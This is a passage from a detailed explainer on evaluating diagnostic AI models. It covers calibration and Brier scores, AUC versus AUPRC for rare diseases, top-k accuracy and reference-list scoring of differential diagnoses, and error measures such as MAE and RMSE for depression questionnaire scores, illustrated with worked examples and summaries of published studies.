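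(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.3² + 0.1²) ÷ 5 = 0.76 ÷ 5 = 0.15

Lower values are better. The table compares these scores with the same scores divided by ten and with a model that gives every patient a probability of 40%, the prevalence.

| Scores | AUC | Average predicted risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 52% | 0.15 |
| Divided by ten | 0.83 | 5.2% | 0.34 |
| 40% for everyone | 0.50 | 40% | 0.24 |

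Dividing the scores by ten more than doubles the Brier score but doesn't change the AUC. The last model has an ECE of 0 but can't distinguish between the patients. Neither good ranking nor calibration is enough on its own to make a model useful.

A Brier score needs a baseline because it depends on prevalence. A model that gives every patient the prevalence as their probability of disease scores 0.25 if half the patients have the disease, but about 0.01 if 1% do. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to this baseline. It is 0.37 for the original scores and -0.43 for the scores divided by ten, so the divided scores do worse than the baseline.

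Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. A researcher can use patients with known diagnoses to fit a formula that converts the model's scores into more accurate probabilities. The correction that Van Calster and colleagues made to ADNEX, described earlier, improved its Brier score but left its AUC unchanged, because the formula kept the patients in the same order. Such a formula can't separate patients who received the same score from the model.

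### Can a language model estimate the probability of a disease?

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these methods on 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts to determine who had sepsis, arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) or congestive heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to two freely available models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. For comparison, they trained a classifier directly on the same measurements.

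The average AUC was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated confidences, so neither method did meaningfully better than guessing. Classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers did better and nearly matched the comparison classifier on sepsis. The table shows the ECE of each method, with the prevalence of each condition in brackets.

| Method | Sepsis (43%) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
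|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, token probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, classifier on internal numbers | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama, token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama, stated confidence | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Llama, classifier on internal numbers | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

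Token probabilities look well calibrated for sepsis only by coincidence. The scores fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient. That range is fairly close to the prevalence of sepsis and further from that of the other two conditions, which roughly matches the pattern in the table.

Llama's stated confidence shows how unstable these numbers can be. Its ECE for heart failure was 0.77 because it greatly overestimated the risk of a condition that only 11% of the patients had. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the ECE fell to 0.01. The model probably switched from giving most patients a high number to giving most a low one, since a patient's sex carries too little information about heart failure to explain such a large drop.

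The experiment put the language models at a disadvantage. They received only measurements, without symptoms or a doctor's notes, and no example patients, while the classifiers were trained on patients from the same hospital. Both language models are also old now. Still, the results are good evidence that we can't assume a next-token probability or a stated percentage is a patient's risk.

Doctors aren't reliably good at estimating probabilities either. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared 553 clinicians with OpenAI's GPT-4, which estimated each probability 100 times. In a pneumonia case where the correct probability before testing was 25% to 42%, the median estimate was 80% for the clinicians and 72% for the model. After a negative test, the correct range was 10% to 19%, and the median estimate was 50% for the clinicians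 and 25% for the model. Across five cases, the model had less error than the clinicians before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two cases, similar in two and less accurate in one. Five cases are too few for a calibration plot, but they suggest that a model's stated probability can be badly wrong and still be more accurate than a typical doctor's.

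### Can it tell when its answer is wrong?

Most studies of newer models instead have the model estimate the probability that its own answer is correct. AUC then measures how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, across questions rather than patients.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared nine models' stated confidence with the token probability of the answer letter they chose, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Stated confidence had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.70, while token probability had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.87. The best model, GPT-4o, was right on 98% of the questions where the token probability was above a chosen threshold and 66% of those below it. Token probability was less useful for some small models in other languages, and Phi-3-Mini's AUC was only 0.56 on questions from mainland China.

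These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because an exam question usually contains enough information to identify one correct answer, while a set of blood tests often leaves the diagnosis uncertain. The model can therefore estimate fairly well whether its exam answers are correct without being able to estimate how common heart failure is among patients with certain test results.

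GPT-4o's results also show why AUC isn't enough. Its token probabilities ranked the answers well, with an AUC of 0.87, but their Brier score of 0.09 was little better than that of a single fixed probability. The model answered 89% of the questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 89% would have scored 0.098.

More recent models are better calibrated, though not uniformly. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical subjects. After each question, the researchers showed the model its answer again and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

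| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini was the second most accurate model but had the second-worst calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A single overall figure can therefore hide subjects in which the confidences are much too high.

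Some of the measured error is due to chance. The researchers calculated ECE separately for each subject, and even a perfectly calibrated model that was 90% confident in every answer would average an ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions, so the small difference between Claude and GPT-5 is hard to interpret. The larger gap between subjects is more convincing, although the questions may also have differed in difficulty.

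Measuring a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree doesn't remove overconfidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used this method because earlier research had found it better than the alternatives. The strongest models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were worse.

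A model may also need to recognize when a record doesn't support a firm diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with published case reports, some of which didn't meet the diagnostic criteria for the disease. Five large commercial models recognized uncertainty with accuracies between 0.45 and 0.65. Smaller models that the researchers had trained on diagnostic criteria reached 0.80 to 0.90. The same criteria defined the correct answers, so part of this lead may reflect familiarity with the test's rules.

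### Precision-recall curves and rare diseases

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Researchers usually estimate the area under it (AUPRC) with average precision, the mean of the precision values recorded each time the threshold reaches another patient with the disease. In the example with five patients, these values are 1/1 and 2/3, for an average of 0.83, which equals the AUC only by coincidence.

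Suppose there are 30 patients without the disease instead of three, with ten at each of the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The AUC is still 0.83, because the same share of pairs is in order. But at a threshold of 0.6, the model flags two patients with the disease and ten without it, so precision is 2/12 and AUPRC falls to 0.58.

Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity to prevalence makes AUPRC the better measure for rare diseases. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) that people misread specificity on ROC plots when few patients have the disease. In the earlier chest-pain example, the false positive rate was only 5.3%, but most flagged patients had no clot. *ESR Essentials* (2025), guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also calls AUPRC "far more informative" at low prevalence.

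Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, disagree. They simulated three models on datasets of 10,000 cases in which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. As positive cases became rarer, each model's AUC and the order of the models stayed the same, but AUPRC changed sharply. Richardson and colleagues argue that this change doesn't mean the models got worse, because precision depends on prevalence. AUPRCs from hospitals with different prevalences therefore can't be compared directly, and subtracting the prevalence or dividing by it didn't fix this in the simulations.

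*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that AUC and AUPRC reward different improvements. If six patients, ranked from highest score to lowest, are healthy, sick, healthy, sick, healthy, healthy, then swapping the first two raises AUC from 0.63 to 0.75, and so does swapping the third and fourth. But AUPRC rises from 0.50 to 0.75 with the first swap and only to 0.58 with the second.

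AUPRC therefore favors ranking the highest-scoring cases correctly. This suits a drug company that can afford to test only a few promising molecules. It suits cancer screening less well, because the patients a screening program is most likely to miss have low scores. AUPRC can also favor groups in which the disease is more common. In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly chose the model version with the best AUPRC. This benefited the group with 5% prevalence, but AUC fell for the group with 1% prevalence. The effect was weaker and less consistent in real datasets, where the groups' prevalences differed less.

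McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is generally better for rare conditions. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that didn't make the claim.

A model can have a high AUC and still produce an impractical number of false alarms. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), a systematic review, raises this concern about models for delirium, or sudden confusion. But AUPRC doesn't give the number of false alarms either, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out. A hospital would learn more from the precision at the threshold it plans to use, measured on patients like its own. AUC is easier to defend than AUPRC for comparing two models when nobody has yet decided how to use them.

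### Comparing a model with a physician

A physician who answers yes or no for each patient has one recall and one false positive rate, which make a single point on the ROC plot. AUC is measured from a model's whole curve, so the physician has no direct equivalent.

The area under straight lines from the physician's point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot is the average of the physician's recall and specificity. Comparing this area with a model's AUC is unfair to the physician. Suppose a physician sees the five patients from the earlier example and flags only the one to whom the model gave 0.9. The physician's recall is 50% and specificity is 100%, so the area is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, the model makes the same five decisions, but its AUC is 0.83.

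To compare a model fairly with a physician, the researcher has to choose a threshold for the model. One option is to match the physician's specificity and compare recall. If a physician finds 80% of clots with a specificity of 90%, the researcher sets the threshold so that the model's specificity is also 90%, then checks whether the model finds more than 80%. Another option is to weigh the consequences of false positives against those of missed diagnoses, which may lead to a different threshold.

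The researcher should fix the threshold before looking at the test results, or choose it using other patients. Picking the threshold that works best on the test patients gives the model an advantage that the physician didn't have. Matching the physician exactly may be impossible if many of the model's scores are tied. If a model gives a confidence of 95% to 4% of the patients without a clot and 90% to another 20%, lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% raises the false positive rate from 4% to 24%, and no threshold gives the physician's 10%.

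## Top-k accuracy, top-k precision and other measures of ranked lists

A model that returns a differential diagnosis has several chances to name the right condition, so its score depends on how many diagnoses from the top of the list count. This cutoff is called k. If k is 3, only the first three diagnoses are scored.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy | Share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k |
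| Top-k precision | Share of the first k diagnoses that are in the reference set |
| Top-k recall | Share of the reference set that is among the first k |
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | Average of 1 ÷ the position of the reference diagnosis, or 0 if it is missing |

Suppose two patients with chest pain both have a pulmonary embolism. For each of them, a physician also wrote a list of four conditions worth considering: pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). The model returns these lists:

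| Position | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |
| 2 | Strained muscle | Heart attack |
| 3 | Acid reflux | Pulmonary embolism |
| 4 | Anxiety | Pericarditis |
| 5 | Shingles | Strained muscle |

A program can score the lists against the final diagnosis alone or against the physician's four conditions.

| Measure | Reference | Patient A | Patient B | Average |
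|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Final diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top-3 accuracy | Final diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal rank | Final diagnosis | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Top-3 precision | Final diagnosis | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Top-3 recall | Final diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top-3 precision | Physician's list | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0.67 |
| Top-3 recall | Physician's list | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |

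Patient A's list is better if only the final diagnosis counts, because it puts the embolism first, but Patient B's list is much closer to the physician's.

### Scoring against one correct diagnosis

Many tests have only one reference diagnosis per case. Top-k recall is then the same as top-k accuracy, because the model finds either all of the reference diagnoses or none. Top-k precision adds no information either. At most one of the first ten diagnoses can be correct, so top-10 precision can't exceed 0.10, even for a model that lists the correct diagnosis in its top ten for every case.

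Top-10 accuracy gives the same credit for a correct diagnosis in first place and in tenth. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) distinguishes between them, with scores of 1 and 0.1, but moving the correct diagnosis from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, as much as moving it from second place off the list. An MRR of 0.5 could therefore come from a model that always ranks the correct diagnosis second, or from one that ranks it first half the time and leaves it off the list the other half.

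Listing more diagnoses, up to the cutoff of k, also tends to raise top-k accuracy, because adding one to the end of the list can turn a miss into a hit but never the reverse. In a test with 50 possible diseases, a program that picked one at random would be right 2% of the time, while one that picked ten would have a top-10 accuracy of 20%. The metric doesn't account for the time, and perhaps tests, a doctor would need to rule out the extra diagnoses.

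### Google's 2023 comparison with clinicians

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Google, shows how much the cutoff and the length of the lists can matter. The researchers gave 302 NEJM conference cases to a version of PaLM 2 further trained on medical text. Two internal medicine physicians worked on each case, first without help and then with either ordinary search tools or the model.

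Each case had five lists of up to ten diagnoses. To score them automatically, the researchers used another Google model, Med-PaLM 2, to check whether each diagnosis was the same as the published one. A list counted as correct for top-10 accuracy if Med-PaLM 2 matched any of its diagnoses to the published one.

| | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
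| Clinicians with search tools | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with the model | 25.2% | 51.8% |

The model was prompted for at least ten diagnoses. Clinicians could give three to ten, and their typical unaided list had six. The model was ahead at every cutoff from 1 to 10. Its longer lists probably widened its lead in top-10 accuracy, but they can't explain its lead in top-1 accuracy.

The comparison between the two kinds of help depends more on the cutoff. Clinicians who used the model beat those who used search tools by 7.3 points in top-10 accuracy but by only 0.9 points in top-1 accuracy, so most of the measured advantage came from correct diagnoses ranked below first. The lists written with the model were also slightly longer. However, the clinicians who used the model had written weaker lists than the other group before getting help, so the final scores may understate how much it helped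 them.

A longer list also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge accepts 3% of wrong diagnoses and its errors are independent. If every diagnosis on a list is wrong, the judge will still accept at least one of them 26% of the time for a list of ten, compared with 17% for a list of six.

The study's results may reflect this problem. Specialists found the correct diagnosis in 54% of the model's lists and about 33% of those that clinicians wrote without help. The automated score was 5 percentage points higher than the specialists' for the model, but almost the same for the clinicians. Extra false matches in the longer lists could produce this pattern, although a difference this small could have other causes. McDuff and colleagues considered the automated and human results broadly comparable.

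### Finding the diagnosis in the first forty words

A top-10 score may also reflect less of the case than readers would expect. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of 50 NEJM cases and asked for a diagnosis, then repeated this with more and more of the text. PrecepTron, the judge model that they had trained on physicians' scores, graded the answers. A typical case presentation has about 1,600 tokens. With 50 tokens or fewer, or about 40 words, GPT-5 got these results:

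| Cutoff | Cases solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 21 of 50 | 42% |
| Top 3 | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| Top 1 | 6 of 50 | 12% |

Lengthening the list from three diagnoses to ten tripled the number of solved cases. Ten guesses based on a patient's age, sex and main complaint can include many of the likely answers, particularly in a series that favors unusual diseases. A high top-10 score on the full cases is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the test results and other details that make up most of the text.

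In the shortest successful example, GPT-5 was given only the fact that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted to the hospital. Its first suggestion was an autoimmune inflammation of the brain, anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, associated with an ovarian tumor. The published diagnosis was the same encephalitis with a germ-cell tumor. Most 19-year-old women in a hospital have something far more common, so this would be a strange first guess about an ordinary patient.

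Buckley and colleagues argue that memorization doesn't explain the results. They used only cases published from 2025 onward, after GPT-5's training cutoff. A smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, showed a similar pattern but needed more text. GPT-5 also scored well when given short openings of cases from two other sets that were not on the internet at the time.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 wasn't recalling the answers to these particular cases. But it may have learned from older cases what kinds of disease the journal tends to publish, which would help it on new cases from the same series but not much in a clinic. The researchers attribute its results to matching a few details to a typical presentation of a disease, which is also part of how doctors reason.

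The 42% is also uncertain because there were only 50 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 56%. GPT-5 answered each case five times, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, so if one success in five was enough, the figure is higher than a single attempt would give.

Some of the accepted answers may also be wrong. In one case, a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5's first three diagnoses were all explanations for an abnormal heart rhythm. The correct diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier treatment for such a rhythm. PrecepTron gave the list full marks. The paper calls this a borderline judgment, but none of the three diagnoses includes the passage. The paper's other three examples from the NEJM cases are more convincing.

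A simple check would be to report a model's score on the opening sentence of each case alongside its score on the full case. If a model scored 42% on the opening sentences and 80% on the full cases, readers would know that the rest of the text had added 38 percentage points.

### Scoring against a reference list

Comparing a model's list with a whole reference list gives credit for plausible diagnoses other than the final one. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) provides about 1.3 million artificial patients for this purpose, with complaints such as cough, sore throat or trouble breathing. Each patient has one of 49 diseases and a reference list with a probability for every condition on it.

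The dataset's "ground truth pathology accuracy" is the share of patients whose simulated disease is on the model's list, or among its first k items. Its precision, recall and F1 measures instead compare the model's list with the reference list. Before scoring, the program removes any diagnosis with a probability of 1% or less from each list. Without this step, a model that gave every disease a tiny probability would have perfect recall.

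The researchers trained one version of a small neural network (not a language model) to predict only the simulated disease and another to predict the reference list.

| Measure | Trained on the disease | Trained on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Disease in first place | 97.2% | Lower than 97.2% |
| Disease anywhere on the list | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Precision against the reference list | 99.4% | 88.3% |
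| Recall against the reference list | 21.9% | 85.0% |
| F1 against the reference list | 31.3% | 83.7% |

The first version almost always listed the disease but included only about a fifth of the other reasonable possibilities. Checking only whether the disease was on the list would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

However, a commercial rule-based program wrote the reference lists, so a high score means only that a model agrees with that program. The researchers discarded patients whose disease the program had failed to list, which hides some of its mistakes. The program ranked the simulated disease first for just over 70% of the remaining patients, so a model that copied the lists perfectly would have a top-1 accuracy of about 70%.

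One sample patient is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain and a collapsed lung. She smokes and has had a collapsed lung before. Her reference list has seven conditions, starting with three heart problems and ending with the collapsed lung, which has a probability of 6%. A model that answered only "collapsed lung" would be right about her disease but have a recall of 1/7. A model that listed only the three heart problems would have a recall of 3/7 and perfect precision, despite missing the disease.

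A doctor who reviewed this patient agreed that she needed careful questions about her heart, because her pain got worse with exertion. So although the reference list poorly predicts what she has, it is a reasonable guide to what a doctor should investigate.

### Two scores for the same first diagnosis

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system called Doctorina on 150 simulated primary care patients in Polish. Eight physicians and four general-purpose models also questioned the patients, then gave a most likely diagnosis and a list of alternatives. Physicians graded the answers.

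The study reports whether the most likely diagnosis matched the designated diagnosis, and whether it matched that diagnosis or an accepted alternative.

| | Matches the designated diagnosis | Matches anything in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% |
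| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

The second column shows what this report calls top-1 precision against a reference set. It considers only the first diagnosis on the respondent's list, though it is easy to mistake for top-k accuracy. The 97.3% therefore doesn't mean that Doctorina's list contained the correct diagnosis in 97.3% of cases. The original plan was to report top-3 accuracy, but the graders recorded this measure instead.

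When any acceptable diagnosis counts as correct, instead of only the designated one, Doctorina's lead over the physicians falls from 25.0 points to 12.3. The physicians rise from last place to fourth, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini, because their first choices often differed from the designated diagnosis but were still acceptable.

The ranking of the physicians against the general-purpose models is approximate, because different reviewers graded those models' answers in a separate round. The reviewers could also see who or what had written each answer, and several of the researchers have ties to Doctorina.

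### How 75% accuracy can become an 80% failure rate

The same answers can score well or badly depending on whether a metric gives partial credit. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 case vignettes. The models' accuracy on differential diagnosis was near 75%, but their "failure rate" was above 80%. Any answer that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure, so a mostly correct list could add to the accuracy and still be a failure.

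A separate example shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose a grader makes six yes-or-no judgments about each list, and the model has a 75% chance of getting each one right. If the judgments are independent, the chance that all six are right is:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.18

The model's average accuracy is 75%, but 82% of its lists contain at least one error.

Real errors usually aren't independent, so one figure can't be calculated from the other. If a model got all six judgments right on three-quarters of the lists and all six wrong on the rest, its accuracy would be 75% and its failure rate 25%. If it made one error on half of the lists and two on the other half, its accuracy would still be 75%, but its failure rate would be 100%.

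Neither figure measures how serious the errors are. A list can fail because it leaves out a heart attack or because it includes an unlikely skin disease. An 80% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that a model would mislead doctors about 80% of patients, and 75% accuracy doesn't mean that three-quarters of its lists are safe to use.

### Partial credit from a tree of diseases

Another approach gives partial credit according to how closely the predicted disease is related to the correct one. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this using ICD-10 codes, which arrange diseases in a tree, from broad chapters such as respiratory diseases, through sections and categories, to specific subcategories.

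A program first converts each diagnosis into a code. It uses embeddings to find the 15 most similar disease names, and GPT-4o picks the best one. This method gave the right code for 93.1% of 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand. The program then adds every broader group that contains each code and calculates precision and recall from the expanded sets.

For example, the code for bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways, expands to three entries: respiratory diseases, chronic diseases of the lower airways, and bronchiectasis itself. The table shows the scores for different answers when bronchiectasis is the only reference diagnosis.

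| Model's answer | Entries in common | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchiectasis | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Bronchitis | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Pneumonia | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Lim and colleagues tested 22 language models on 730 DDXPlus patients, asking for five diagnoses per patient. MediPhi, a small medical model based on Microsoft's Phi, ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy but 2nd by the new measure. The researchers conclude that ordinary measures undervalue models like MediPhi.

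In one example, a 48-year-old woman had bronchiectasis. GPT-4o's list included the correct diagnosis and MediPhi's didn't, but MediPhi scored 0.57 and GPT-4o scored 0.21. MediPhi scored higher because it listed bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, which were all on the reference list, while GPT-4o's only match was bronchiectasis.

Almost all of this change comes from replacing the final diagnosis with the reference list, and the disease tree has little to do with it. When only direct matches count, MediPhi found three of the five reference diagnoses with five guesses, for an F1 of 0.60, and GPT-4o found one, for an F1 of 0.20. The study's main comparison has the same problem, because it changes both the reference and the way of giving credit. Scoring all 22 models with an ordinary F1 against the reference lists would show how much the tree adds.

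Distance in the tree also doesn't reliably reflect how harmful a mistake is. Stable angina is predictable chest pain during exertion, while unstable angina needs emergency care. Both belong to the same ICD-10 category, so a model that confuses them scores 0.75. Pulmonary embolism and pneumonia can cause similar symptoms, but a model that confuses them scores 0 because ICD-10 puts the first under circulatory diseases and the second under respiratory diseases.

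### Grading the whole list

A judge can instead use a rubric that covers the correct diagnosis, its position and the other items together. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) does this for 191 published cases involving scans of the brain and spine. The model starts with the patient's history and requests scans one at a time. It then gives four diagnoses with a probability for each, and Gemini 3 Flash scores the list from 0 to 3.

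| Score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 3 | The correct diagnosis in a prominent place, with the other items mostly from the reference list |
| 2 | The correct diagnosis or something very close, but with weak ranking or poor coverage of the reference list |
| 1 | One or more accepted alternatives, but the list is weak overall |
| 0 | Mostly wrong diagnoses, with little overlap with the reference list |

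Unlike top-k accuracy, this rubric gives less credit to a list that contains the correct diagnosis among poor alternatives. But the judge must also penalize most diagnoses outside the reference list, even plausible ones. If the published case left out a sensible possibility, a model that includes it can lose marks.

Across 13 models, the average score was 0.36 out of 1 for the list and 0.30 for the first diagnosis alone. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both scores, so the list score added little to the comparison between models. The list score is more useful for checking whether a particular model's alternative diagnoses are sensible.

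The judge is a weak point because its scores matched a human grader's about 74% of the time, even after the researchers reduced the four grades to acceptable and unacceptable. Three language models agreed with each other 91% to 94% of the time on the same test, so agreement between judges would have been a misleading sign of accuracy. These figures also cover other kinds of scores, such as the location of the disease. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the models tested, and it came second to another Google model on both the list and the first diagnosis. This doesn't prove that the judge favored Google's models, but human grades for all the leading models would be more convincing.

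*DDx-TRACE* also scores the probabilities a model gives its diagnoses. It adds the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and any accepted alternatives, then subtracts the rest. If a model gives the correct diagnosis 50%, an accepted alternative 20% and two wrong diagnoses 15% each, it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This lowers the score of a model that is confident about wrong diagnoses. But a model that put all its probability on accepted alternatives would score 1, the maximum, without naming the correct diagnosis.

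As with the shortened NEJM cases, models kept much of their score without most of the evidence. Five models averaged 0.39 for their first diagnosis when they could request scans and 0.26, two-thirds as much, when they had only the patient's history.

### The position of a dangerous condition

None of these list measures gives extra credit for putting a dangerous condition where a doctor will act on it. Suppose one patient has a pulmonary embolism and another has a strained muscle. The model gives them these lists:

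| Position | Patient with an embolism | Patient with a strained muscle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strained muscle | Pulmonary embolism |
| 2 | Acid reflux | Acid reflux |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism | Strained muscle |

Both lists rank the correct diagnosis third, so they have the same top-1 accuracy, top-3 accuracy and reciprocal rank. But the first list is far more dangerous, because it ranks a clot below two minor conditions. A reference list doesn't solve this problem, because both lists also have perfect precision and recall if the reference list contains all three conditions.

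DDXPlus includes a severity level for every disease, which a researcher could use to give dangerous conditions more weight. Fansi Tchango and colleagues treated all diseases as equally important in their experiments, although they note that doctors make a point of ruling out severe ones.

Researchers can report how often a model includes a time-critical condition in its first three diagnoses when the patient has it. They would also need to report how often the model does this when the patient doesn't. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score for heart attacks, pulmonary embolisms and aortic dissections by starting every list with those three.

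The best cutoff depends on what the doctor has to do next. A quick ECG and a blood test can help rule out a heart attack listed eighth, but a doctor would probably want a stronger reason before ordering a CT scan for an aortic dissection in the same position.

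## Error measures for severity scores and other numbers

A language model can also output a quantity, such as a patient's total on a depression questionnaire, a cognitive test score or a disease severity grade. Few predictions match the true number exactly, so researchers measure how far off they are. A risk, such as a 20% chance of a stroke, is also a number, but the Brier score and calibration plot described earlier suit risks better.

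Much of the research on language models uses the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8). Patients rate how often each of eight symptoms, such as poor sleep, has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The total runs from 0 to 24, and 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen for depression. The PHQ-9 adds a question about suicidal thoughts, which raises the maximum to 27. Predicting one of these totals isn't the same as diagnosing depression.

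### MAE, MSE, RMSE and R-squared

All four measures start from each patient's error, the predicted score minus the true one.

| Measure | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average of the errors, ignoring their signs | Points |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average of the squared errors | Points squared |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √MSE | Points |
| R-squared (R²) | 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances of the true scores from their mean) | None |

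R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that gives every patient the mean score, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose ten patients complete the PHQ-8, and eight score 4 and two score 18. One model predicts 4 for every patient. Another predicts 3 points too high for every patient, so it gives 7 for the first eight and 21 for the other two.

| | Always answers 4 | Always 3 points too high |
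|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| MSE | 39.2 | 9.0 |
| RMSE | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| R² | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| Patients on the correct side of the cut-off | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Depressed patients found | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The first model has the lower MAE even though its output doesn't depend on the patient. Its two errors of 14 points add up to 28, while the second model's ten errors of 3 points add up to 30. Under MAE, one error of 14 points counts slightly less than five errors of 3.

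A model that gives every patient the same score gets its lowest MAE by choosing the median. If more than half of the patients are well, the median is a healthy score, so a model can get a fairly low MAE by calling everyone healthy. RMSE penalizes the large errors this causes for sick patients more heavily because it squares errors before averaging them, so a 14-point error counts about 22 times as much as a 3-point one. RMSE is never lower than MAE, and a large gap between them is a sign that the model's scores are very far off for a few patients.

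### The error of a constant guess

Like accuracy, MAE needs a baseline. The most common test set is DAIC-WOZ, which has 189 interviews in which adults talked to an animated interviewer controlled by a person. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) counted 86 participants with PHQ-8 scores of 0 to 4, 46 with 5 to 9, 30 with 10 to 14, and 27 with 15 or more. If everyone scored in the middle of their band, guessing 5 for every participant would give an MAE of about 5.

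The method in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) did clearly better than that. A language model rated 23 features of each interview, such as how hopeless the person sounded, and a linear formula used the ratings to predict the PHQ-8 total. The MAE was 2.91 on 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews and 2.86 on 86 newer ones with a fully automated interviewer. Asking the language model directly for a severity score gave MAEs of 3.51 and 3.87. When the researchers replaced the 23 features with answers to questions unrelated to depression, the MAE rose to 5.12 and 5.45, about as bad as guessing the same score for everyone.

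*EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) builds this comparison into its measure by dividing a model's MAE by the MAE of a program that always gives the median score from the training data. A result of 1 means that the model is no better than that program. In the example with ten patients, the model that always answers 4 gets 1, which shows that it is useless. But the other model gets 1.07, so the ratio still wrongly ranks it as worse.

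The new system had an MAE of 2.47 on 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews, compared with 2.82 for Lee and colleagues' method when it was rerun in the same study. The 0.35-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.39 across the new system's training runs, so a single run could easily have favored the older method.

Percentage improvements also need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which combining several lines of reasoning cut the MAE of depression predictions by nearly half. On DAIC-WOZ, a model that halved its error from 10 points to 5 would do only as well as guessing the same score for everyone.

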